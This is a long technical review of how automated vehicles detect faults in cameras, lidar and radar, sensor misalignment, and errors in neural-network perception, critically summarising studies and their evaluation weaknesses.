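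Early networks divided the image into square tiles and classified each one. SoilingNet used tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, and its successor TiledSoilingNet used 4 by 4. Recordings of dirty lenses are scarce, so DirtyGAN was trained to add realistic dirt to clean images. The extra training data raised detection accuracy by 18%, according to *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025), which also describes a separate network for sun glare.

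Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used networks that label each pixel, rather than each tile, as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Thin dust that shifts colours but leaves lines straight is transparent, a water drop that bends lines but leaves objects recognisable is semi-transparent, and mud is opaque. The best of nine networks labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. TiledSoilingNet scored 87.4%, but on different data, because Valeo, a supplier to carmakers, trained it on 76,448 images and released only 5,000 of them.

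The 94% can also hide errors in transparent regions, which cover about 12% of the pixels, so a network that mislabelled half of them would lose only six points. Beránek and colleagues found that the public dataset placed frames from the same sequence, usually seven or eight shots of one scene, in both the training and the test data, so they divided the data again by sequence. They also found wrong, oversimplified or inconsistent labels on roughly half of the images, and removed these from some of their training sets but not from the test set. Some of the remaining 6% error may therefore come from the annotators rather than the network.

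*VALISENS* (2025) reports road tests of how a damaged or partly blocked lens affects object detection. A standard detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with one partly covered by a leaf. The project also trained a classifier to recognise blocked lenses and defective image sensors directly from raw images, partly using faults that the researchers physically created.

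Fog can affect the whole image evenly, so there may be no dirty region to mark. An older check, described in the survey *Sensor-Based Prognostic Health Management of Advanced Driver Assistance System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), examines a small area around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road seem to meet. It measures how strong rapid changes in brightness from pixel to pixel are relative to gradual ones, because fog blurs fine detail and weakens the rapid changes more.

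*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) replaces the hand-made measure with a learned one. A small extra network uses features from an object detector to turn each image into a list of numbers. Training pulls together the lists of images with the same kind and strength of degradation, whatever they show, so a foggy street ends up closer to a foggy forest than to the same street on a clear day. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between an image's list and that of a typical clean image, or one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If the clean image's list is (1, 0), a slightly blurred image at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.2 and a badly blurred one at (0, 1) scores 1. The score covers the whole image, so it does not show where the problem is.

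Software can detect dead pixels and frozen frames without a neural network. A dead pixel keeps the same value while its neighbours change with the scene, so software can find it by comparing them over a few minutes of driving. In a working camera, random noise makes two pictures of even a motionless scene differ slightly, so identical frames in a row point to a freeze. However, a working camera can also produce identical frames when the picture is completely black, as in a dark garage, or completely white, as when facing the sun. Checking whether the wheels are turning while the image stays the same helps to tell these cases from a freeze. The single-image networks above cannot catch a freeze because detecting one requires comparing frames.

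### Thin point clouds and blocked lidar

Counting returning laser pulses alone can't reliably show whether smoke, fog or dirt has weakened a lidar, because the count also drops when a car leaves a street lined with buildings and enters open fields. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) reviews the older methods with a focus on lidar. More recent work combines many measures so that the result doesn't depend on any single one.

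Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, built such a monitor for a wheeled robot in underground tunnels. For each lidar scan, software divides the space into 3-metre cubes and calculates the density of points in every occupied cube. It describes the scan with twelve numbers, including the number of points, the average density and its spread, the strength of the returns, the age of the scan, the robot's rotation, and the gap between the lidar and radar estimates of the robot's position.

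An LSTM autoencoder reconstructs the twelve numbers for the latest 100 scans. Mukherjee and colleagues trained it on one healthy drive and set the alarm threshold at the level that 1% of healthy windows exceed. The network runs only when a new scan arrives, so it cannot detect that the lidar has stopped. A separate timer raises an alarm if the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. After either alarm, the robot switches from lidar to radar to track its position.

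The monitor caused no unnecessary switches on healthy drives. In dense artificial smoke, the scans kept arriving but got worse in one tunnel and stopped in another, and the robot switched to radar both times. The accuracy of its position after the switch is uncertain because the tunnels had no independent position reference. The researchers instead compared the result with the radar estimate, which a system running on radar is bound to match.

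The timing suits a slow robot better than a car. The lidar produced about five scans a second, so 100 scans cover 20 seconds. The software averages the score over the latest 50 results, or 10 seconds. Severe smoke can push the average over the threshold sooner, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds that the timer alone allows.

A blocked sector of a lidar's view is easier to recognise than a general thinning of its points, because dirt on the housing moves with the car. If one 20-degree slice stays empty while the car passes houses, hedges and parked vehicles, the cause is probably on the sensor. *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (2026) describes blockage as common but little investigated. It fits separate statistical models to the way groups of points move in normal and in blocked scenes, then forecasts blockages with whichever model fits better.

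For a surface that fills a lidar's beam, the returned power falls with the square of the distance, so a laser that has lost half its power reaches about 71% as far, or 141 metres instead of 200. If a lidar has many lasers, a monitor can compare each with its neighbours, which hit nearly the same surfaces. This comparison won't reveal the decline if all the lasers age at the same rate, so the monitor then needs an object of known reflectivity, such as a standard road sign, to measure it.

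### Why radar faults have few examples

Radar loses range slowly as its signal weakens. Its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a fault that halves the signal-to-noise ratio shortens a 200-metre range to about 168 metres. A receiver channel that has lost gain can show less power than the others. Dirt or ice over the antenna weakens all the echoes relative to the noise.

Radar ghost targets are often mirror images of real objects. If a car drives 4 metres from a metal barrier, reflections can make the radar detect a second car 4 metres behind the barrier, moving in step with the first. A monitor can check for this mirror pattern, or check whether the second car is behind a solid surface that the lidar detects.

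Few studies have tested such checks on real radar faults, and the hardware-failure model that Possenti and colleagues cite is for an airborne radar. Researchers can record weather problems by driving through bad weather, but they have to create hardware faults deliberately. Most public radar recordings also contain processed data, which has lost much of the difference between the receiver channels.

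Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Rad-R*, created four faults on a real radar mounted on a car. They shook it with a motor, turned it by 5 or 10 degrees, covered 30% or 60% of it with a plastic sheet, and taped copper foil over 6 or 10 of its 16 receiving antennas. Each fault had a mild and a severe version, each recorded for five minutes. The rotation was nearly invisible in the usual range-and-speed picture, because turning the radar a few degrees doesn't change an object's distance or speed. The rotation shows up in small timing differences between antennas, which the picture averages away.

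The best networks had F1 scores above 0.98 when trained on the first 80% of each recording and tested on the last 20%. That test is easy because a network can succeed by recognising the recording. Small offsets in the radar's channels stay constant for five minutes and identify the file as reliably as the fault does. Mallick and colleagues therefore also trained networks on one fault severity and tested them on the other. Standard image networks fell to 0.63 or below, and a network that read raw signals with their absolute phase fell to 0.49. A version that discarded the constant offsets and overall signal strength reached 0.66.

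Even 0.66 is optimistic, because the researchers used test scores to choose the best point in training. Without that selection, the same network scored about 0.60. All the recordings come from one radar on one day, with a maximum range of 15 metres, so they cannot show how well a detector works in a different car or on a motorway. Another version's score rose to 0.76 with five labelled frames per fault from the new recording, which suggests that a little data from the actual vehicle could help a lot.

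### What half a degree does

Suppose a lidar has turned half a degree to the left on its mount, and the software still assumes that it points straight ahead. An object 100 metres away then appears at the wrong place, by

100 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.87 metres.

A half-degree error in a sensor's alignment shifts an object 100 metres away by about 87 centimetres, a quarter of the width of a motorway lane. At 20 metres the shift is only 17 centimetres, so nearby objects look almost right while a distant car may seem to straddle the lane line. With a 2-degree error, the shift at 100 metres is 3.5 metres, a whole lane. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) note in *FlowCalib* that the vehicle may then overlook a car in its own lane, or brake for one in the next lane and endanger the traffic behind.

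If the lidar instead slides 10 centimetres sideways without turning, every object shifts by 10 centimetres at any distance. In a camera image, a sideways displacement shifts near objects more than distant ones, while a rotation shifts them about equally. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-degree rotation shifts everything near the centre by about 9 pixels, while a 10-centimetre displacement shifts an object by 10 pixels at 10 metres and by one pixel at 100 metres. Software can use these patterns to distinguish rotation from displacement.

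### Finding misalignment from paired images and point clouds

A vehicle can check the calibration between its lidar and camera by drawing the lidar points onto the camera image, using the stored positions and angles of the two sensors. If those values are correct, the jump in distance at the side of a parked van falls on the van's edge in the image. If there is a rotation error, all the distance jumps miss their edges in the same direction. Levinson and Thrun (2013) tested whether small changes to the calibration improved this match, since an improvement meant the calibration was probably off.

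Neural networks replaced hand-picked edges with learned features. To train RegNet, CalibNet and similar networks, researchers take well-aligned recordings, shift and rotate the lidar points by a random amount, and have the network output the correction. They don't need to label the errors by hand because they know the amount they applied.

Estimating the full correction is slow and not always necessary. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, check only whether the sensors are aligned. One small network processes the image and another processes the projected lidar points. The training loss depends on the distance D between the two sets of features at each position in the image. The loss is D² for an aligned pair, and for a misaligned pair it is (4 − D)² when D is below 4 and zero otherwise. Training therefore pulls matching features together and pushes the others apart.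 A final classifier then learns to tell from the features whether the sensors are aligned.

On KITTI, a public driving dataset, the detector correctly classified 99.1% of cases that mixed rotation and displacement errors. It detected 98.2% of the misaligned pairs with no false alarms and took 26.5 milliseconds per pair on a powerful data-centre graphics card. An earlier learned detector was less accurate overall (95.1%) and took 161 milliseconds, but it detected slightly more of the misaligned pairs (99.1%). When the researchers falsified the camera's internal settings, such as its focal length, the new detector caught 88% to 93% of the errors, though it had never trained on them.

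The test was easier than real driving would be, because its "aligned" pairs were off by at most 0.1 degrees and its misaligned pairs by at least 0.5. A real mount that slips gradually passes through the untested range in between. The half-degree error in the example above is at the lower limit of the misalignments tested.

An alarm based on comparing two sensors doesn't show which one has moved. Most correction networks always adjust the lidar points. If the camera is at fault, this makes matters worse by shifting correct lidar data to match it.

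*FlowCalib* checks whether a lidar is misaligned using only the lidar's own data. When a car drives straight ahead, buildings and signs should appear to move straight backwards. If the lidar has turned 2 degrees, they appear to drift sideways by 0.7 metres for every 20 metres of travel. The software estimates how each point has moved between scans, and a network classifies the pattern. In tests on the nuScenes driving dataset, it was right 81% of the time. It caught about 96% of pure yaw errors (rotation to the left or right) but only 25% of pure pitch errors (tilting up or down), which shift the whole scene almost uniformly.

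False alarms are the larger obstacle. *FlowCalib* classified 26% of correctly aligned samples as misaligned. At two samples a second, the system would raise a false alarm about every two seconds unless the software combined many samples. The researchers also removed moving vehicles from the data using human-made labels, which a car on the road does not have.

After an alarm, a vehicle can try to recalibrate itself while driving, but a bad correction may be worse than the original error. *CalibSwitch* (2026) therefore stores the latest estimate separately from the calibration that perception uses, so a doubtful new estimate need not take effect. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) adds a confidence check before applying any correction. Its tests used artificial drift, and an attempt to extend the method to motion tracking gave a negative result.

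### Radar as the referee

A monitor can also skip the vote among sensors and treat one of them as the reference. Hou, Li and Li (2023), in *Fault Diagnosis of the Autonomous Driving Perception System Based on Information Fusion*, used one simulated radar to check one simulated camera. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Fault Diagnosis Method for Autonomous Driving Sensing Systems*, extended the idea to lidar and to a real car. Their method works as follows:

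1. Software groups nearby radar echoes into clusters and treats each cluster as the true position of an object. Isolated echoes count as noise.
2. One neural network finds objects in the lidar data, and another finds them in the camera image.
3. The software converts all three sets of positions into pixel coordinates on the camera image.
4. It measures the distance in the image from each radar object to the matching camera object and to the matching lidar object.
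5. A camera deviation of 30% or more, or a lidar deviation of 15% or more, counts as a fault. Below 10% and 5% the sensors count as healthy, and values in between count as a "deviation fault". The limits are generous because the networks finish their work at different times, which makes moving objects seem displaced.
6. If there is a fault, a second stage identifies its type from changes in entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. An image of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally common shades has 2 bits. Noise tends to raise the entropy, while a frozen sensor keeps it constant. A small convolutional network reads the entropy over time and chooses among twelve fault types.

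The twelve types include missing lidar points, a narrowed lidar view, image noise, misalignment, and repeated frames. Jin and colleagues injected all of them artificially at five strengths. Detection was 96.9% accurate on nuScenes recordings and 95.3% on a car driving around a university campus in Chengdu, with no false alarms in the fault-free runs. Detection took 0.87 seconds on average on the car. On the recordings, misalignment took longest to detect, at 1.28 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 38 metres.

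The paper reports 90.1% accuracy in identifying the fault type on the recordings and 82.9% on the car. These figures seem to describe the network's average confidence more than its success rate, since the paper also reports no wrong identifications on the recordings. The road test used the same software-generated faults, so it shows that the method runs on a vehicle computer, but not that it recognises a cracked lens or a failing laser.

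The method depends on the radar being right, and Jin and colleagues state that they ignored its gaps and errors. The table shows what the comparison reveals if the radar is wrong.

| Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Conclusion if the radar is right | What else could be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | no fault | all three miss the same object |
| differ | agree | camera fault | the camera's view is blocked or too dark |
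| agree | differ | lidar fault | the lidar hit a very dark or mirror-like surface |
| differ | differ | camera and lidar fault, or misalignment | the radar itself is faulty or has turned |

The last row is especially hard to apply in fog. Trusting the radar prevents the vehicle from dismissing a real car ahead because the camera and lidar are blinded. On a clear day, however, a ghost target also shows up on the radar but not on the camera or lidar. The vehicle should brake for the car and not for the ghost, but it cannot tell them apart by comparing the sensors alone. The distance rule does not apply either, because an object that the camera has missed has no position to measure from. Self-checks can help. If the image has lost its fine detail and the lidar returns have thinned out, fog is the more likely explanation.

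The radar also cannot serve as a reference when it detects too little. On an empty road it may have no clusters to compare, and a distant pedestrian may return too few echoes to form one. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes an alternative that compares independent sources without assuming that any of them is fault-free. This avoids relying on a faulty radar, but it makes the faulty part harder to locate.

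### Why good fusion can hide a bad sensor

Fusion software combines data from several sensors into one picture, and the best versions keep working when one sensor weakens. If a lidar correctly measures a distance of 50 metres and a fogged camera estimates 44, an equal average gives 47 metres. If the software has learned to give a fogged camera only 10% of the weight, the result is 49.4 metres. Fusion networks apply a similar weighting to their internal learned features.

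Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods in general mask a degraded sensor without identifying it or the cause, so a good result gives no sign that the camera is failing. The weights that fusion gives each sensor don't reliably diagnose a fault either, because a healthy camera may get a low weight at night or for an object half hidden behind a lorry.

*FlowCalib* tested four leading fusion networks by rotating either the lidar or the camera input, creating the same relative error between the two sensors each time. Object detection got much worse with the rotated lidar but barely changed with the rotated camera, because the networks rely mainly on lidar to locate objects. A monitor that checked only the quality of the fused result would therefore miss the camera fault.

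With the camera at 10%, the vehicle also depends almost entirely on the lidar. If the lidar later fails, the camera may no longer be able to compensate, leaving the vehicle without a usable view of its surroundings. A separate health estimate for each sensor would give the vehicle a reason to slow down before then. The tunnel robot of Mukherjee and colleagues has such an estimate for its lidar and explicitly switches sensors when the estimate becomes poor. The estimate doesn't identify the cause, because smoke, mud on the housing and a weakening laser can all raise the same reconstruction error.

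## How can a monitor tell that the perception software is wrong?

A working camera can capture a sharp image of a pedestrian, and the neural network that processes the image can still report an empty road. Checks for dirt, sparse point clouds and misalignment don't detect this error. According to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), the basic difficulty is that a vehicle on the road has no correct answer to compare with the network's output.

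The network's own confidence scores aren't enough to reveal its errors, because a detector scores only the objects it reports, and a pedestrian it has missed may not be among them. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used the highest score in each lidar scan as a warning sign, with low values treated as suspicious. The AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect.

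Monitors rely on indirect evidence. They can measure how much an input differs from the training data, learn from the detector's past misses, or compare the outputs of several perception modules. Comparing modules gives the most specific diagnosis, but it produces no alarm when all the modules miss the same pedestrian.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to make more mistakes on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike their training data. Engineers usually measure how unfamiliar an image is by using the network's features, the numbers that its inner layers calculate from the image. One method stores the features of many training images and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest stored ones. For example, if images had only two features and the nearest training image were at (0.5, 0.5), a new image at (0.5, 0.6) would score 0.1 and one at (0.8, 0.9) would score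 0.5. Another method fits a bell curve to the training features and divides a new image's squared deviation from the mean by the variance. This is the Kalman filter's chi-squared score, applied to image features instead of speeds.

Monitors that reject unfamiliar images need no examples of the network's mistakes, but the network may handle an unfamiliar image well. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes tests of such a monitor on a network that uses camera images to help aircraft land. The monitor was good at rejecting corrupted images, but with fog or image noise it also rejected many images that the network processed correctly.

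A network can also fail on a familiar image, such as an ordinary street with a person half hidden behind a van. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether three unfamiliarity scores could pick out the images in which YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed a person. On COCO, a collection of everyday photos, the AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. On sketches, paintings and other unusual images, the best of the three reached 0.69.

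### Learning from the detector's own misses

A more direct approach is to run the detector on images in which people have marked every pedestrian, record where it missed someone, and train a second network to predict those misses. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction is one such monitor.

The monitor compares how YOLOv8 and DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on photos without human labels, process the same photo. It takes features from three layers of YOLOv8, which correspond to small, medium and large objects, and mixes in some information from DINO. It then condenses the result into a vector of 64 numbers, and condenses DINO's output for the photo into a second vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, so it is highest when they point in the same direction. The monitor is trained to make the angle small when YOLOv8 found everyone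 in the photo and large when it missed at least one person. It raises an alarm if the score falls below 0.843, which means the angle is more than about 33 degrees.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tuned the monitor on 64,115 COCO photos and tested it on 2,693 others. They set the threshold so that the monitor would raise a false alarm on about 5% of the photos in which YOLOv8 missed no one. YOLOv8 detected 64.3% of the people in all the test photos and 84.5% of those in the photos that the monitor accepted. The monitor's AUC was 0.93.

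Most of the gain seems to come from using the labelled misses and combining two networks. The figure was still 83.7% when an ordinary classifier replaced the angle. A classifier that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%.

The 84.5% counts only people in accepted photos. A photo of a crowd is much more likely to contain a miss than a photo of one person, so the monitor may do well partly by rejecting crowds. A car would then have to slow down at every crowded crossing. The improvement was also much smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six new visual styles, the share of people detected rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, and in the bad-weather photos it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives about 85% for new styles, which contradicts its own results. The researchers did not use driving data or measure how long it takes to run DINO alongside the detector.

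TRIM applies the same idea to lidar on recordings from real drives, with weaker results. It summarises the activity in the detector's inner layers with statistics such as the mean and maximum. A small network then uses the summaries of the last four scans to predict whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.69 for a version that used one scan at a time.

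The detector missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test scans. To catch 95% of these, the monitor, TRIM, would raise false alarms on 76% of the other scans, so about four in five alarms would be false. Even to catch half of them, it would raise false alarms on 24% of the other scans. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, and don't claim that it can assure safety by itself.

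### Tracing a disagreement to its source

If the camera software reports a clear road and the lidar software reports a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a general method for working out which. The method treats a perception system as a set of modules that each produce an output. Each module and output has a list of failure modes, or ways it can go wrong. For example, a neural network may receive an input unlike its training data, and its list of obstacles may lack a pedestrian. Diagnostic tests compare the outputs and return "pass" or "fail", and a diagnostic graph connects each test to the failure modes that could make it fail. The paper uses "fault" and "failure" interchangeably, and includes wrong answers from software that runs as written.

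Their simplest example has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines the two lists of obstacles. Each of the three modules has one failure mode, and so does each of the three outputs. One test compares the lidar obstacles with the camera obstacles, and the other compares the camera obstacles with the fused ones. The example assumes that a test fails whenever at least one of the two outputs is wrong, that a module and its output always fail together, and that fusion may still be right when its inputs are wrong. If both tests fail, there are five possible explanations:

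| What went wrong | Active failure modes |
|---|---|
| camera | 2 |
| camera and fusion | 4 |
| lidar and fusion | 4 |
| lidar and camera | 4 |
| lidar, camera and fusion | 6 |

If at most two failure modes can be active, only the first explanation remains, and the camera detector is at fault. A module and its output count as separate failure modes, so a limit of two allows only one faulty component. With a limit of four, four of the five explanations remain.

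Antonante and colleagues tried three kinds of algorithm for choosing among explanations. The simplest looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that could have produced the test results. In this example, that set contains only the camera failure.

Real tests are unreliable, so another algorithm, called a factor graph, uses probabilities. Suppose each component has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a test fails 90% of the time when a component is faulty and 5% of the time when the components are healthy. If both tests fail, a camera fault is 19 times as likely as simultaneous lidar and fusion faults, and 4.5 times as likely as two false alarms. But if only the test between lidar and camera fails, a false alarm is twice as likely as a lidar fault, so the algorithm reports that nothing is wrong.

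A graph neural network learns to diagnose failures from labelled examples. It has a node for every test and every failure mode, and it connects nodes that belong to the same test. A test's node starts with the test's result, and a failure mode's node starts with how often that failure occurred in the training data. In each layer, every node combines its numbers with those of its neighbours, using learned weights.

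For example, suppose a third test compares lidar with fusion and passes, while the other two tests fail. If a fail counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the tests connected to the camera output average 1 and those connected to the lidar and fusion outputs average 0.5, so the camera stands out. No test checks the modules directly, so information about them arrives through their outputs in later layers. A final layer converts each node's numbers into a probability that its failure mode is active.

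### What κ-diagnosability promises

A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable (kappa-diagnosable) if any possible set of test results is enough to identify every active failure mode when no more than κ are active. The number κ measures how much useful redundancy a system has.

The idea comes from research in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) explains it with five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. A faulty processor's test results may be right or wrong. Suppose the fifth processor's test shows that the first is faulty, and all the other tests pass. The first may be the only faulty processor, or the second may be faulty too, because only the faulty first processor tested it. The ring can therefore always identify one faulty processor, but not always two. Always identifying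 two requires at least five processors, each tested by at least two others.

For perception software, κ depends on how the tests behave when something is wrong. In the 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues calculated it for a larger system, with lidar, camera, radar and fusion, under three assumptions:

| Behaviour of each test | κ |
|---|---|
| always fails if anything it checks is wrong | 5 |
| may pass if everything it checks is wrong, but fails if only some of it is | 3 |
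| may pass whenever something is wrong | 0 |

The middle row allows for the lidar and the camera both missing the same pedestrian, so their lists agree. The assumption in the last row is the easiest to satisfy in practice, but it gives no guarantee.

With a κ of 3, the diagnosis may still succeed when four failure modes are active, but this isn't guaranteed. κ also doesn't measure how likely that is. A single cause, such as heavy rain, could activate many failure modes at once. For tests that give wrong results at random, the guarantee is instead a statistical bound on the average number of mistakes.

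### The Apollo experiments

Antonante and colleagues tested their algorithms in a driving simulator on Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Each of the four modules had one failure mode, and each of their outputs had three: a missed or invented object, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong object type. The monitor used 18 tests to compare every pair of outputs for each of these errors.

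The researchers built ten scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road, and varied the weather and time of day. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, collected 1,650 snapshots and used 165 of them for the final evaluation. The simulator supplied the correct answers.

The table shows how often each method was right about whether a failure mode was active (identification) and about whether there was any fault at all (detection).

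| Method | Identification, all | Identification, modules only | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network for identification (GraphSAGE) | 92.8% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less trusted sensor | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything in a failed test | 84.9% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The "less trusted sensor" rule uses a fixed ranking of radar, fusion, lidar and camera, in that order. It came within a point of the best method overall and was better at identifying faulty modules. The factor graph beat GraphSAGE by only 12 of 2,640 individual answers. Treating every failed test as a fault worked better for detection, because the factor graph sometimes dismisses a failed test as a false alarm.

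The identification scores look high partly because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. GraphSAGE caught only 61% of the active ones, and 87% of the failures it reported were real. The factor graph caught 67%, and 85% of the failures it reported were real. Combining two consecutive snapshots raised the factor graph's overall accuracy only slightly, to 93.6%.

In a separate scenario that the algorithms had not been trained on, a deer crossed the road. The camera software missed the deer and the radar detected it, so the test comparing them failed. The factor graph raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. At its speed of 8.4 metres per second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds, with no false alarms. The experiment measured only the warning, and the alarm did not trigger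 the brakes.

The alarm also stopped for a few metres before the collision, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the lidar software missed it. This left no disagreement to detect, so every test passed.

### Readable rules and test manoeuvres

The diagnostic graph needs several sensors that cover the same area. Two designs from 2025 work with a single camera.

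Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, linked a detector's misses to driving conditions through rules that people can read. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a situation can partly match a condition. The algorithm formed ten groups of similar conditions from 6,127 recorded driving images and predicted misses for two of them. One was a city street on a clear night, with a dark, low-contrast image. Such a rule can go directly into a description of where and when the software may drive. However, people labeled the weather and time of day, which a car would have to determine itself.

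The rules were much less useful as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues tested them on images in which the detector sometimes overlooked a stopped car ahead. These dangerous misses occurred in about 0.5% of the images. The rules caught none of them, though they raised false alarms on only 3.2% of the images. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught some of the misses but raised false alarms on 43% of the images. The researchers attribute the result to the test conditions, which already excluded the situations in which the detector was least reliable.

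*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes diagnostic software that calculates what the test results would be if a particular fault were present. The tests measure, for example, how many recognisable points an image contains and how many of these stay in the same place while the vehicle moves. The software compares the actual results with the prediction for each possible fault and updates the probabilities. Suppose a broken lens and a featureless scene are equally likely at first. If the actual result is four times as likely with a broken lens, the probabilities become 80% and 20%.

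When two faults would produce similar results, the software scores possible movements by how much they would make the results differ, minus a penalty for leaving the planned path. For example, a car might shift slightly within its lane. A mark on the lens would stay in the same place in the image, while an object on the road would move.

The method was tested on a simulated spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid. All the methods compared, including fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the method that chose the spacecraft's movements identified the mild ones. That method assumes there is only one fault at a time, and a car in traffic has much less freedom to move than a spacecraft.

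### The Connected Dependability Cage

In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology, where the test-bench studies also took place, combine two monitors in one vehicle. A function monitor compares perception networks with one another, and an anomaly monitor checks for unfamiliar scenes.

The function monitor compares the networks' lists of objects only within a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not raise an alarm. If one network differs too much from the others in an object's type, distance or size, a voting mechanism excludes that network from the fused result.

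The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and similar networks to check whether a camera image resembles the training data. If it does not, the car is designed to switch to a simpler perception program without learned components, which groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop, and a human operator in a remote control centre can step in. Both monitors save the data from each alarm for retraining.

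Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor could not identify which one was wrong.

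In the other test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded data, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded. The retrained network had seen this scene, so the test does not show how it would respond to a person lying in a different position or place.

The study reports no detection or false alarm rates. It tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the simpler program, which would keep the car driving after an alarm.

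### When the monitor misses the same pedestrian

A monitor that uses the same image or network as the perception software may fail for the same reason. If a pedestrian in dark clothes is barely distinguishable from the background, the image gives both systems little information about the pedestrian.

The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector and its monitor each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation r, the probability is

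p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the 1% miss rate. With a correlation of 0.6, this gives about 0.6%, or 60 times as many shared misses.

The value of 0.6 comes from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). They trained pairs of networks to classify simple images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the two networks had different designs and separate training data, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.6. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Road scenes are very different from handwritten characters, so the correlation in a car's perception system could be higher or lower.

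The designs differ in how much they share with the software they check. Only the Dependability Cage has run on a real car.

| Monitor | What it shares with the software it checks | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | the image and the detector's features | everyday photos and artwork |
| TRIM | the lidar scan and the detector's features | recorded drives |
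| Diagnostic graph | the modules' outputs, at least one of which must be right | driving simulator |
| Fuzzy rules | the image, for measures such as brightness | recorded driving images |
| Counterfactual diagnosis | the camera and intermediate results | simulated spacecraft |
| Cage, function monitor | the networks' outputs, at least one of which must be right | car in a car park |
| Cage, anomaly monitor | the camera image | car in a car park |

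Some monitors check the perception software with a different sensor. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that uses lidar to check whether a camera network has labelled the parts of a scene plausibly. Another monitor runs a detector on images from two cameras and treats an object that appears in only one result as a possible miss. The second camera helps if the miss depends on the exact view, but much less in darkness or fog, which affect both cameras. Gottschalk and colleagues used different views of the same object to stand in for different sensors. They found that this reduced the correlation between errors more effectively than separate training did, but the errors were still not independent.

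The monitor built by Zimmermann and colleagues accepted some photos and artwork in new visual styles as safe, although YOLOv8 had missed about two thirds of the people in them on average. They argue that the monitor is safe by default, even though both of its networks use the same image. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to a right angle, so an unfamiliar image that confuses either network should produce a large angle and set off the alarm. However, networks do not produce random numbers when an image is unfamiliar, so the angle can still be small.

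The simpler program in the Dependability Cage is another safeguard against perception errors, because fixed geometric rules are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a trained network. But it depends on the lidar, so it would not help if the pedestrian returned too few laser points to form a cluster. It also takes over only after the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, and an ordinary-looking street with a missed pedestrian may not trigger one.

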